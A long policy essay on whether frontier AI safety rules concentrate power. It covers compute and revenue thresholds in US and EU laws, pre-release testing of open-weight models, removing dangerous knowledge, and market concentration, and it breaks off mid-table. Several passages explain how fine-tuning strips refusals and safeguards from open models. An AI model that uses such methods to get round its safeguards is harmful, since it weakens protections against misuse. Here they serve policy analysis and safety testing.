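Even the sign of ΔT is uncertain. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that as hacking abilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview spread, fewer people will be needed to disrupt a government at a critical moment, which makes some kinds of coup more plausible. If so, a rule that slows the spread could reduce the risks of both tyranny and extinction, with no trade-off between them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about exclusive access, which suggests the same rule could raise the risk of tyranny. Both concerns can be right, since a capability could be dangerous whether one group has it or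 thousands do.

The best defense of testing rules is that they would leave most of the means of recovery in place. Several companies would still build frontier models, courts could still overrule the regulator, and voters could still remove the government. The American order that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models in June 2026 was a sweeping use of state power, but it was temporary. A critic can answer that a testing agency might grow into something much stronger, as escape velocity would suggest. Advocates should include that possibility in ΔT, and it may well be the largest part.

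A single controlled project is much harder to defend in this way. It would raise the chance of tyranny by giving a small group exclusive access to the strongest AI, and it would lower r by removing the rivals on whom Caplan's argument depends. Supporters could reply that ending the race would reduce the risk of extinction more than any testing rule could. That reduction would have to be very large, and a single project with no one outside to check its work might not achieve it.

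Bostrom's later work on the "vulnerable world", in which some future invention destroys civilization unless governments can watch and restrain almost everyone, raises the same problem. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* criticizes that work, but its author conceded to a commenter that Bostrom offers this as one reason for mass surveillance and global governance, to weigh against others. The asymmetry argument should be read the same way, as a reason to accept some risk of abuse. How much risk people should accept depends on whether they could still undo the abuse.

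Lawmakers can make mistakes in safety laws easier to correct by making the laws temporary. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep options open, alongside preventing autocracy after AGI. A testing law, for example, could expire after a few years unless the legislature renewed it. But an expiry date protects people only while the legislature is still free to let the law lapse.

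## How many developers the rules cover

The replies so far accept that safety rules may concentrate power, and argue that the protection justifies this. Advocates also argue, more modestly, that the rules would bind only a few very large companies and so can't be what keeps everyone else out. Representative Scott Franklin of Florida made this argument in July 2026 for the FRONTIER Act, a bill to regulate frontier developers nationally. He said it focused only on "the handful of companies" at the front of the field, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Amodei went further in the August exchange, saying that California's SB 53, and the stricter SB 1047 that the governor vetoed in 2024, "completely exempt" companies below a certain size.

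Unlike most claims in this dispute, these are ones that anybody can check by reading the laws and counting.

### Estimating the computation

Nearly all the rules start from a compute threshold. A common estimate of the computation used in training is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. As the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter.

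A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. This is 3.6 times a threshold of 10^25 and about a third of a threshold of 10^26. With the same amount of text, a model would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach the higher threshold.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

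The compute thresholds are easier to judge in dollars. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. Then 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, 10^25 costs $14 million, and 10^23 costs $140,000, leaving aside salaries and failed experiments. A threshold of 10^26 exempts almost every developer by itself, but a threshold of 10^25 doesn't, since plenty of medium-sized companies could find $14 million.

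### Where each rule draws the line

The figures below for the European law and SB 1047 come from *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Two members of Congress released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026, and the FRONTIER Act grew out of it.

| Rule | Training computation | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | 10^25 for the heaviest duties, or designation by the EU's AI Office; 10^23 for basic duties | None |
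| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Over 10^26; a lower line for fine-tuned models | Over $100 million in training computation; $10 million for fine-tuned models |
| SB 53, California (in force since January 2026) | Over 10^26 | None for basic duties; over $500 million in yearly revenue for the rest |
| RAISE Act, New York (in force from January 2027) | Over 10^26 | As in SB 53 |
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million in yearly revenue for any duty; over $500 million for the rest |
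| FRONTIER Act (introduced July 2026) | Over 10^26 | Middle tier, over three years: more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. Top tier: $5 billion and $10 billion |
| Anthropic's proposal (June 2026) | Over 10^25 | Over $500 million in yearly AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending |

The European law is the exception to the claim that the rules cover only a handful of companies. Its basic duties, on technical documentation and copyright, begin at a level of computation that costs about as much as an engineer's salary. The law exempts most open models from the documentation duties.

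The American rules have mostly become narrower during negotiation. New York's bill originally applied to models above 10^26 FLOP that had cost over $100 million in computation, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Legislators dropped a second category that covered cheaper models made by distillation. The final version adopted California's $500 million revenue test for large developers and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The federal draft then added the $50 million floor, which the state laws don't have, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

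A narrow federal rule could even reduce the burden on small developers. Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the draft she co-sponsored would override that law for three years and leave start-ups and open-source developers exempt.

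### What SB 53 asks of smaller developers

Amodei's statement about SB 53 is wrong as a description of the law that California enacted. The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces, defines a frontier developer by computation alone. Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or begun to, has these duties whatever their revenue:

- publish a short report with each new model, giving its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer;
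- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk;
- let employees who work on safety report serious dangers without retaliation, and tell them of this right.

Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also write and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and report regularly to the state on the risks of models they use internally. Only they face the civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. An employee of a smaller developer could still sue over retaliation.

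Earlier drafts of the bill may explain the mistake. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that incident reporting and employee protections at first applied only to large developers.

The mistake makes little practical difference to an ordinary start-up. The duties apply only after a training run that costs roughly $140 million, and most of the required report would fit on a product page. SB 53 therefore leaves nearly all small companies alone, but because of its compute threshold rather than its revenue test. Amodei is more accurate about SB 1047, which covered only models that met a cost threshold of $100 million in computation for a new model or $10 million for a fine-tuned one. But the bill would also have required operators of computing clusters to check on their customers.

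### Counting models and companies

According to CSIS, Epoch AI's estimates as of May 2026 put three models above 10^26 FLOP: Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI, and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI. About 15 more were between 10^25 and 10^26. By these estimates, the strictest American laws would apply to two companies.

The real number is almost certainly higher. Developers of closed models rarely publish how much computation they used, so a model can be missing from the list because outsiders can't estimate its figure. None of Anthropic's or Google's models is among the three, although both companies were at the frontier. An Epoch AI tally from June 2025 already included more than 30 models above 10^25, so the count depends a good deal on how much guesswork is accepted.

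The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta as companies that Anthropic's proposed test would cover. That list may be a little short, since the test also covers a company with little AI revenue if it trains a large enough model and spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A full list would probably still include only about ten American companies.

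Anthropic's test might not cover some developers that worry safety advocates. It would exempt a Chinese start-up such as Moonshot or Z.ai, however capable its open models, if the company earned less than $500 million a year from AI and spent less than $1 billion on research. That fits Amodei's aim of sparing challengers, but it doesn't fit well with his demand that governments test strong open models as well as closed ones.

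### Why a fixed line catches more developers each year

The number of covered models will rise even if the law stays the same, because computation gets cheaper. If its price falls by 30% a year, a training run that costs $140 million now will cost about $24 million in five years, and many more organizations will be able to afford one. The rules will then cover them even though they are no closer to the frontier than they are today.

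*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26 (both are 90% intervals). It also forecasts that a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the computation used to train the largest model so far, would include only about 14 to 16 new models each year. The number of developers would be smaller than the number of models, since one company may release several. But a law with a fixed threshold and no other test could apply to dozens of developers by the end of the decade.

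Money tests slow this down. The amount of computation needed to meet SB 1047's $100 million cost test would have risen as prices fell. At the same rate of decline, $100 million would buy about six times as much computation after five years. A revenue test depends on the size of the company, which cheaper chips don't change directly. Anthropic would also adjust its proposed revenue threshold for inflation, whereas SB 53's $500 million threshold is fixed.

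But a revenue test can miss a rich laboratory that sells nothing. That gap matters to anyone worried about unaccountable power, especially if the laboratory is secretive. Safe Superintelligence, for example, started in 2024 with the prospect of billions of dollars and a plan to release no product until it had built a superintelligence. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) doesn't count a company with less than $50 million in revenue as a frontier developer, however much it spends on training. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a similar gap in its upper tiers, which require both revenue and spending. Anthropic's proposal avoids this by requiring either revenue or spending.

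Periodic review makes it possible to correct thresholds that no longer fit. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change SB 53's definitions, taking into account whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them. The legislature then decides. Anthropic (2026) would have a government agency review the criteria at least once a year. The FRONTIER Act requires a review at least every two years and lets the responsible official raise the thresholds by regulation, but not lower them.

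### The cost of complying

The number of companies covered matters more if compliance is expensive. Neither SB 53 nor the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the federal draft from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office gives a figure for what a company would pay. The summary does give the public cost of supervision. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, and let it charge fees to large developers and their auditors. Trahan's office puts the center's existing budget at $15 million.

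If compliance took a hypothetical 50 specialists at $500,000 each, it would cost a company $25 million a year, whatever its size. That is 5% of revenue for a company just above SB 53's revenue threshold, but less than 0.04% for Anthropic at its summer 2026 revenue of $65 billion a year. A company with revenue of $50 million would have to spend half of it. An exemption therefore spares small firms a heavy burden, but among the firms still covered, a fixed cost favors the largest. The FRONTIER Act's tiers partly address this. Companies in the middle tier must hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow their own safety frameworks, while only those in the top tier undergo the more demanding assessment of whether the framework is good enough.

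### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, who later advised the White House on AI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, argue that whether the rules apply should depend mainly on the company. As an example, they suggest covering companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They think five to ten American firms build frontier systems.

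Their case against compute thresholds begins with OpenAI's o1 models of late 2024. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering, so its performance improved with the computation used on each question as well as in training. A smaller version, o1-mini, was almost certainly below the 10^26 threshold but beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming.

Training computation is also becoming harder to define. Developers now use one model to write training material for another, and it is unclear whether the computation used to write that material should count. They also restart failed runs partway through, and may one day have models that never stop learning. A legislature can decide what counts in each case, but two states might decide differently, and a company could arrange its training to stay just under the threshold.

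A law also cannot easily avoid the problem by applying only to models with dangerous abilities. People do not yet agree on how to measure those abilities, and a company would have a reason not to look for them if finding one would bring it under regulation.

Their strongest argument is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A company could let a foreign government steal a training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security. Hundreds of small models working together might be more dangerous than one large one. A rule that applies to the whole company can cover all these dangers. Its trigger would also need changing less often, because the list of companies spending $1 billion a year changes more slowly than the list of top models.

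A developer could try to evade such a rule by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. But courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and the laws in the table count affiliates together. An attempt would also be easy to notice because there are so few firms at the frontier.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal has a lot in common with the recent bills. Under SB 53, whether a developer is covered depends on its model, and how heavily it is regulated depends on its revenue. Anthropic's spending test uses $1 billion, the figure Ball and Ramakrishnan gave as an illustration. But a company-based rule depends on the danger staying with the biggest companies, and they admit that it may not. If dangerous capabilities spread widely, they write, "we do not have any very good answer" for systems behind the frontier. Strict limits on possessing such models would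 threaten personal liberty and might not work, so they recommend massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

### People and dangers outside the count

A count of regulated companies leaves out the people who depend on them. Howard's complaint was about access to models more than paperwork, and a rule that binds a single company can affect whether a million people get its weights. Both federal bills list the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change in how a model is deployed that calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. Neither definition forbids release, but a developer of an open model would have to vouch for a model it could never withdraw. Cautious lawyers may advise it to withhold the weights, which would hurt users the law doesn't regulate.

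The newer laws protect people who adapt an open model. SB 53 covers a developer only if it used the threshold amount of computation itself, so a hobbyist or university that fine-tunes a very large model isn't covered. The newer state bills that CSIS compared also leave out the most controversial idea in SB 1047, a requirement that developers be able to shut models down.

Cheap but dangerous models are a harder problem. Governor Gavin Newsom gave this as a reason for vetoing SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the ones it covered, or more so. Distillation makes this more likely, since it can give a small model some of the abilities of a much larger one. New York's abandoned category for distilled models would have covered some of these, but not small, capable models built in other ways.

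Advocates' argument about proliferation implies that dangerous capabilities will keep getting cheaper to develop. If so, a rule that covers only a handful of developers will eventually miss dangerous models, and extending it to those models will bring in more developers. Anthropic acknowledges that the computation needed for dangerous models may fall and that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. Advocates can therefore say that the rules cover very few developers now, but they can't honestly promise that this will last.

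Critics who expect lawmakers to lower the thresholds can cite the laws themselves. SB 53's opening findings state that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed". New York's financial regulator has broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The EU's AI Office can already place an individual model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP in the highest tier.

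The FRONTIER Act's rule that officials may only raise the thresholds is the clearest answer to this fear, although Congress could still lower them. But an official who discovered that a cheap model was dangerous would have to wait for new legislation, which Congress may not pass quickly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

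Being regulated could also become an unfair advantage. The companies on a short list get to know the officials, help write the standards, and can tell customers that the government has examined their models. CSIS found that largely the same companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, had advised regulators on all the American and international rules it compared. By June 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreements to test models from five companies before release. Anthropic's framework would add channels for covered developers to warn one another about attempts to copy their models by distillation. That may be sensible security, but it would also give a few established companies a shared way to watch for challengers.

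Lawmakers can give the covered developers duties that benefit people outside that group. The Great American AI Act draft would require large frontier developers to give the maintainers of critical open-source software access to their models for security work. That would have helped with one complaint about Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic alone chose which defenders got access. A testing body could also let developers of any size apply for an evaluation, so that a small company could earn the same official credibility as a large one.

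## Support for open weights below a danger threshold

The American laws and bills cover so few developers that they affect almost no open models. Many safety advocates would defend that result on principle, because they think developers should be free to publish a model's weights unless tests show that it has dangerous capabilities. They can welcome nearly every open model that exists today and still oppose releasing the next one if it tests as dangerous.

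### From test to release

No law sets out the whole procedure, but the advocates' proposals imply something like this:

1. Test the model for dangerous capabilities, such as designing pathogens or carrying out complete cyberattacks.
2. Compare the results with what people can already do using other models and published information.
3. If the model adds danger, judge whether its safeguards would hold against people who try to remove them.
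4. Publish the weights, release them in stages, or withhold them.

Testers have to examine the model as an attacker would use it. A model that refuses to design a pathogen may comply after someone fine-tunes it, so testers need to remove the refusals first and add any tools an attacker could add. If the model still can't do anything dangerous, its safeguards don't matter and the developer can publish its weights.

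Some models that do well on such tests still pass the comparison. On July 23, 2026, a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, British and American government testers published a joint evaluation that found the model significantly weaker at hacking than other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). That is a good reason not to restrict K3 over hacking. The result also depends on the date, since a model that fails the comparison in March may pass it in July if another developer has published an equally dangerous model in between.

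Judging safeguards is the hardest step, because testers have to predict what everyone who downloads the model will try. Suppose each attempt to remove a model's safeguards has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. A testing team that makes 50 attempts has only about a 5% chance of succeeding. If users make 5,000 attempts after release, the chance that at least one works is over 99%, and whoever succeeds can publish a copy without the safeguards. Hugging Face already hosts thousands of such copies, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. Users attack closed models too, but the developer can fix a weakness when somebody finds it. A cautious tester would therefore assume that ordinary safeguards do very little to make an open model safer.

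A developer whose model fails the danger test can still sell access through its own servers, give the weights to selected defenders, and publish them some months later. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) likewise look for options between fully open and fully closed models.

In 2024 NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, took up part of this approach. It recommended collecting better evidence about open models, with standard audits that the government could make compulsory if appropriate. But Transformer points out that each developer still decides for itself whether to release a model.

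### How much open models worry safety advocates

In Anthropic's July 2026 statement, Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or impose deep repression. Open weights have little to do with that danger, because the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

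His second fear is misuse and misalignment, where he thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones because it is very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use. But he wants to use tests to determine whether a particular model is too dangerous. Open and closed models would face the same tests, and less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He says testing would have to be global to be effective, and he thinks even the Chinese government might take part, since it has its own reasons to prevent biological weapons.

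The blogger Scott Alexander is more relaxed, calling himself neutral in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He doubts that open weights are sustainable in the long term, but would rather wait for that to become clear than spend political capital on a ban. He points out that nobody knows how to align closed models either. If the big companies did learn how, he expects they would have about six months to warn everyone and prepare before open models caught up. Most of the 2026 measurements put open models only three or four months behind closed ones, which would leave less time than he assumes.

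By November 2026, some writers on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers post, were arguing that open models are not the immediate problem and that governments should stop or slow frontier development instead. Some of them also see a use for open models that trail the frontier slightly, since smaller accidents might persuade the public to act before a larger one, though this depends on the accidents staying small.

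Others want tighter limits. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* objects that the built-in guardrails Amodei values in Anthropic's own models do little for an open model, because fine-tuning can undo them. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests that all models, including Chinese open models, might have to pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before entering the market. Hendrycks and colleagues go further, proposing an international ban for models with expert skills in virology.

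A threshold that restricts only models capable of catastrophe also allows models that already do serious harm. Stephen Casper, who researches the safety of open models, makes this point in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, which monitors child abuse imagery, people who use AI to make such images prefer open models because they can run them offline, where hardly anyone can detect what they are doing. Testing whether a model can help with pathogens or cyberattacks would not identify this harm, so those models would pass.

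### The dispute of July 2026

Parts of the Trump administration tried to restrict Chinese open models in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a license. The White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped these plans, but some of them had left by the time Kimi K3 appeared on July 16, 2026.

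Within days, Axios reported that a ban on open models was gaining momentum again. Sacks wrote on July 19 that the leading closed developers wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models.

The administration then tried to distinguish openness from theft. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, defended open models and ordinary distillation, but accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarizes New York Times reporting, adds that officials discussed stopping American cloud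 companies from doing business with Chinese developers of open models.

On July 24 Microsoft and other companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, Microsoft shepherded the letter and 235 companies signed it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, became its public face. The signatories included the chipmakers AMD and Intel, developers of open models such as Meta and Mistral, and Gavin Baker's firm, Atreides Management. Google and OpenAI held back at first, then signed over the weekend. Anthropic did not sign, and Amodei published his statement on July 27.

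Amodei agreed with more of the letter than his absence from it suggested:

| The signatories' position | Amodei's response |
|---|---|
| Open weights widen access and give customers more control | Agrees |
| They strengthen competition | Agrees, at least for some uses |
| Targeted laws and contracts should deal with unlawful distillation | Agrees, and wants a crackdown on large operations |
| Governments should not prohibit open weights | Agrees, but wants mandatory tests for the most capable models |
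| Openness helps people develop safeguards | Thinks the opposite is at least as likely |
| Broad access helps defenders | Doubts that it helps them more than attackers, especially in biology |

The signatories acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wants the evidence before release. This is the most important difference between them, because nobody can withhold a model's weights once they have been released. A law that applies only after harm has occurred can protect people only from later models. But a rule based on predicted harm will sometimes hold back models that would have been harmless.

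The New York Times reported, according to The Decoder's summary, that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. This is consistent with Amodei's claim that Anthropic never advocated a ban on open weights, since the company openly supports controls on chips and distillation. But it means Anthropic wanted the government to hold back some of its competitors. Artzi complained at the time, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), that self-interest on all sides was keeping the debate shallow.

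After the industry protested, the administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. In November, Reason's *China has become an excuse to crack down on AI freedom* (2026) accused foreign policy hawks and safety activists of trying to stop companies from running open models on their own computers. On December 2, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance was still lobbying for access to open-weight models.

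### Open weights in the White House testing framework

In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Press reports in August differed on whether the scheme covered open models.

On August 4 officials previewed the framework for companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that day that the framework defined a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and stated that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same exemption. But Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) cited people familiar with the meeting who said officials were considering adding open models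 later. On August 13 PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier capability.

The reports are consistent if the earlier ones described the August 4 version, which exempted open models, and the later ones described officials' intention, or at least willingness, to end the exemption for the strongest models. Outsiders could not easily tell whether officials had ended it, because the White House kept the framework secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text had still not been published by September 10. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on September 9 that the definition of a covered model was among the questions still unanswered.

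The exemption for open-weight models is the opposite of what the advocates' reasoning supports, because the government would test models that their developers can still change or withdraw and skip the ones that nobody can recall. The exemption was good news for critics who fear a closed oligopoly, although Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

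Moonshot and Alibaba were never likely to join a voluntary American scheme. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that many of the best open models are Chinese, and that the administration seems to fear a closed oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

The advocates' position would be much easier to carry out if developers could build models that stay safe after anyone modifies them. One approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats and trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on such text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million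 tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards could withstand. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

That is an impressive result, but the attack took little compute. By the usual formula, training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes 6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, which costs less than $20 if a rented chip is $2 an hour. The attacker's main obstacle would be finding the text, which would fill a couple of thousand books. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it, for instance through a search tool. Filtering is therefore more effective against a beginner than against someone who already has the right documents.

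Amodei also mentions research by AE Studio and Anthropic on modular training, which aims to confine dangerous knowledge to one part of a model that the developer can then remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) tested a technique of this kind on a small model trained on English Wikipedia. Articles about biology changed only a set-aside group of weights, which the researchers deleted after training. When some of the articles were mislabeled, this removed biology knowledge with less loss of other knowledge than filtering the training data did. Restoring the biology knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did with an earlier method that removes knowledge after training. These results may not hold for frontier models, which are much larger and trained on more varied data. The developer could also keep the complete version for itself while everyone else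 got the reduced one.

Both techniques suit biology better than hacking. Most users would never notice if a model lacked advanced knowledge of virology, but programming is one of the main things people want from AI, and a model that is good at writing software tends to be good at finding flaws in it.

### Whether openness always comes second

Critics object that a danger threshold would permanently keep the best models closed. The most capable models are the most likely to fail a test for dangerous capabilities, so open models would always lag behind closed ones. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that precaution would leave users and businesses dependent on a handful of firms for paid services.

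The gap could widen. Suppose frontier models improve at a steady rate while society's defenses, and therefore the level of capability that is safe to publish, improve half as fast. Two years after the frontier first crosses the danger threshold, the best model that is safe to publish only matches the frontier of a year earlier. The gap then grows by six months every year, and it stops growing only if defenses improve as fast as the models do.

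Judging each model by the danger it adds to what is already available limits the gap between open models and the frontier, as long as developers outside the rule keep releasing open models. With the best Chinese open model about three months behind the frontier, an American developer could argue that releasing a similar model adds no danger. But American open models would then follow Chinese ones, a loss of leadership that Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns against. If China joined the testing, as Amodei hopes, only better defenses would limit the gap, so the charge that the policy concentrates power gets stronger as the policy succeeds.

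Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, describes people for whom closed models can't replace open ones. Alex Gladstein is chief strategy officer of the Human Rights Foundation, which trains activists to use AI. He imagines a dissident planning a protest overnight. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions, a government can demand them, and a spy can steal them. She also may not have a credit card the company accepts. If she runs an open model on her own laptop, nobody else sees what she asks. Activists he has worked with have used AI agents to build apps for the families of jailed dissidents and tools for communicating when the internet goes down.

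Advocates can answer that open models lagged behind closed ones before any law required a delay, because closed developers had more money and chips. A model that passed its tests would come out about as soon as it does now. A narrow test for biological danger would deprive the dissident of very little, since planning a protest doesn't require skill at designing viruses. Hardware is a bigger obstacle for her at present. The strongest open models are far too large for her laptop, and Gladstein says the ones that fit on a phone are too weak to run the personal agents activists need. A few months' delay in publishing the largest models might therefore not affect her much.

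This answer is weaker when the danger is hacking. An activist whose government breaks into phones needs a model that can find weaknesses in her software, and the same model could help an attacker. The best open model available to her may also be Chinese, and HRF, Gladstein's organization, has warned about relying on a model from a company under an authoritarian regime. Giving selected defenders early access could help if they included human rights groups, but someone would have to choose the groups, and many dissidents could not safely apply.

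Advocates therefore concede that some people who have done nothing wrong will have to either wait for the strongest models or trust a company with their secrets. If nobody finds a defense against a particular danger, those who wait will do so indefinitely, while a government that can train its own models won't have to wait.

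## Whether frontier AI concentrates without regulation

Advocates also reply that frontier AI would be concentrated even without regulation. In the August exchange with Baker and Sacks, Amodei attributed this to scaling laws, a pattern researchers found across many models in which performance improves predictably as a developer uses more computation. Building the best model therefore takes a great deal of money, whatever the law requires.

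The timing supports Amodei. AI computing capacity was concentrated before American safety rules took effect, so those rules can't have caused it. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. California's SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and Congress had passed no law on frontier models.

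### Why large developers have lower costs

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, set out the economics early on. A developer pays a large fixed cost to train a model, and then a small cost each time somebody uses it. If F is the fixed cost, q is the number of customers and c is the cost of serving each one, then

average cost per customer = F/q + c

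Suppose that two developers each spend $10 billion on a training run, sell the model for one year, and spend $60 on serving each customer. The developer with 20 million customers has an average cost of $500 + $60 = $560 per customer, while the one with 500 million has an average cost of $20 + $60 = $80. At a price of $100, the larger developer makes $20 per customer and the smaller one loses $460.

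If a company's average cost keeps falling as it grows, one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two. Economists call this a natural monopoly. Vipra and Korinek note that a single producer would avoid the waste of training several large models for the same tasks, but would have substantial market power.

No single training run is known to have cost $10 billion. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, estimates that the most expensive one up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. But Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, only a tenth of it on final runs for released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and other research. The $10 billion figure is more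 realistic as the cost of all the work leading up to a new model.

Serving customers has also become a large expense. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its computation in 2025 about equally between research and serving users. If the fixed cost per customer (F/q) equals the cost of serving each customer (c), doubling the number of customers lowers the average cost by a quarter, and growth can never lower it by more than half. Scale still lowers the average cost, but less than it does for ordinary software, where an extra copy costs almost nothing.

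Large developers have other advantages. Chips are scarce, and the leaders have reserved many of them, which leaves fewer for start-ups to rent. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found contracts for $630 billion of computing capacity in Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, 70% of which the company cannot cancel. Few engineers have built a frontier model, and most of them work for a leading company, so a newcomer has to pay them to leave. Developers can also use conversations with users to improve their models, although Vipra and Korinek (2023) thought this effect was fairly minor.

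AI that speeds up its own maker's research could matter more than any of these. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of its code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. How much this extends a lead depends on rivals' tools. If a leader's AI lets it do 1.5 months of research in a month while its rivals get no help, it pulls ahead by half a month every month. If the rivals' slightly older models let them do 1.4 months' worth, it gains only a tenth of a month. The leader gains more if it keeps its best model to itself.

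### Five rivals at the frontier

These arguments predict fewer frontier developers than there are. Epoch AI estimated how much computing capacity five of them were using in December 2025, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips:

| Developer | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
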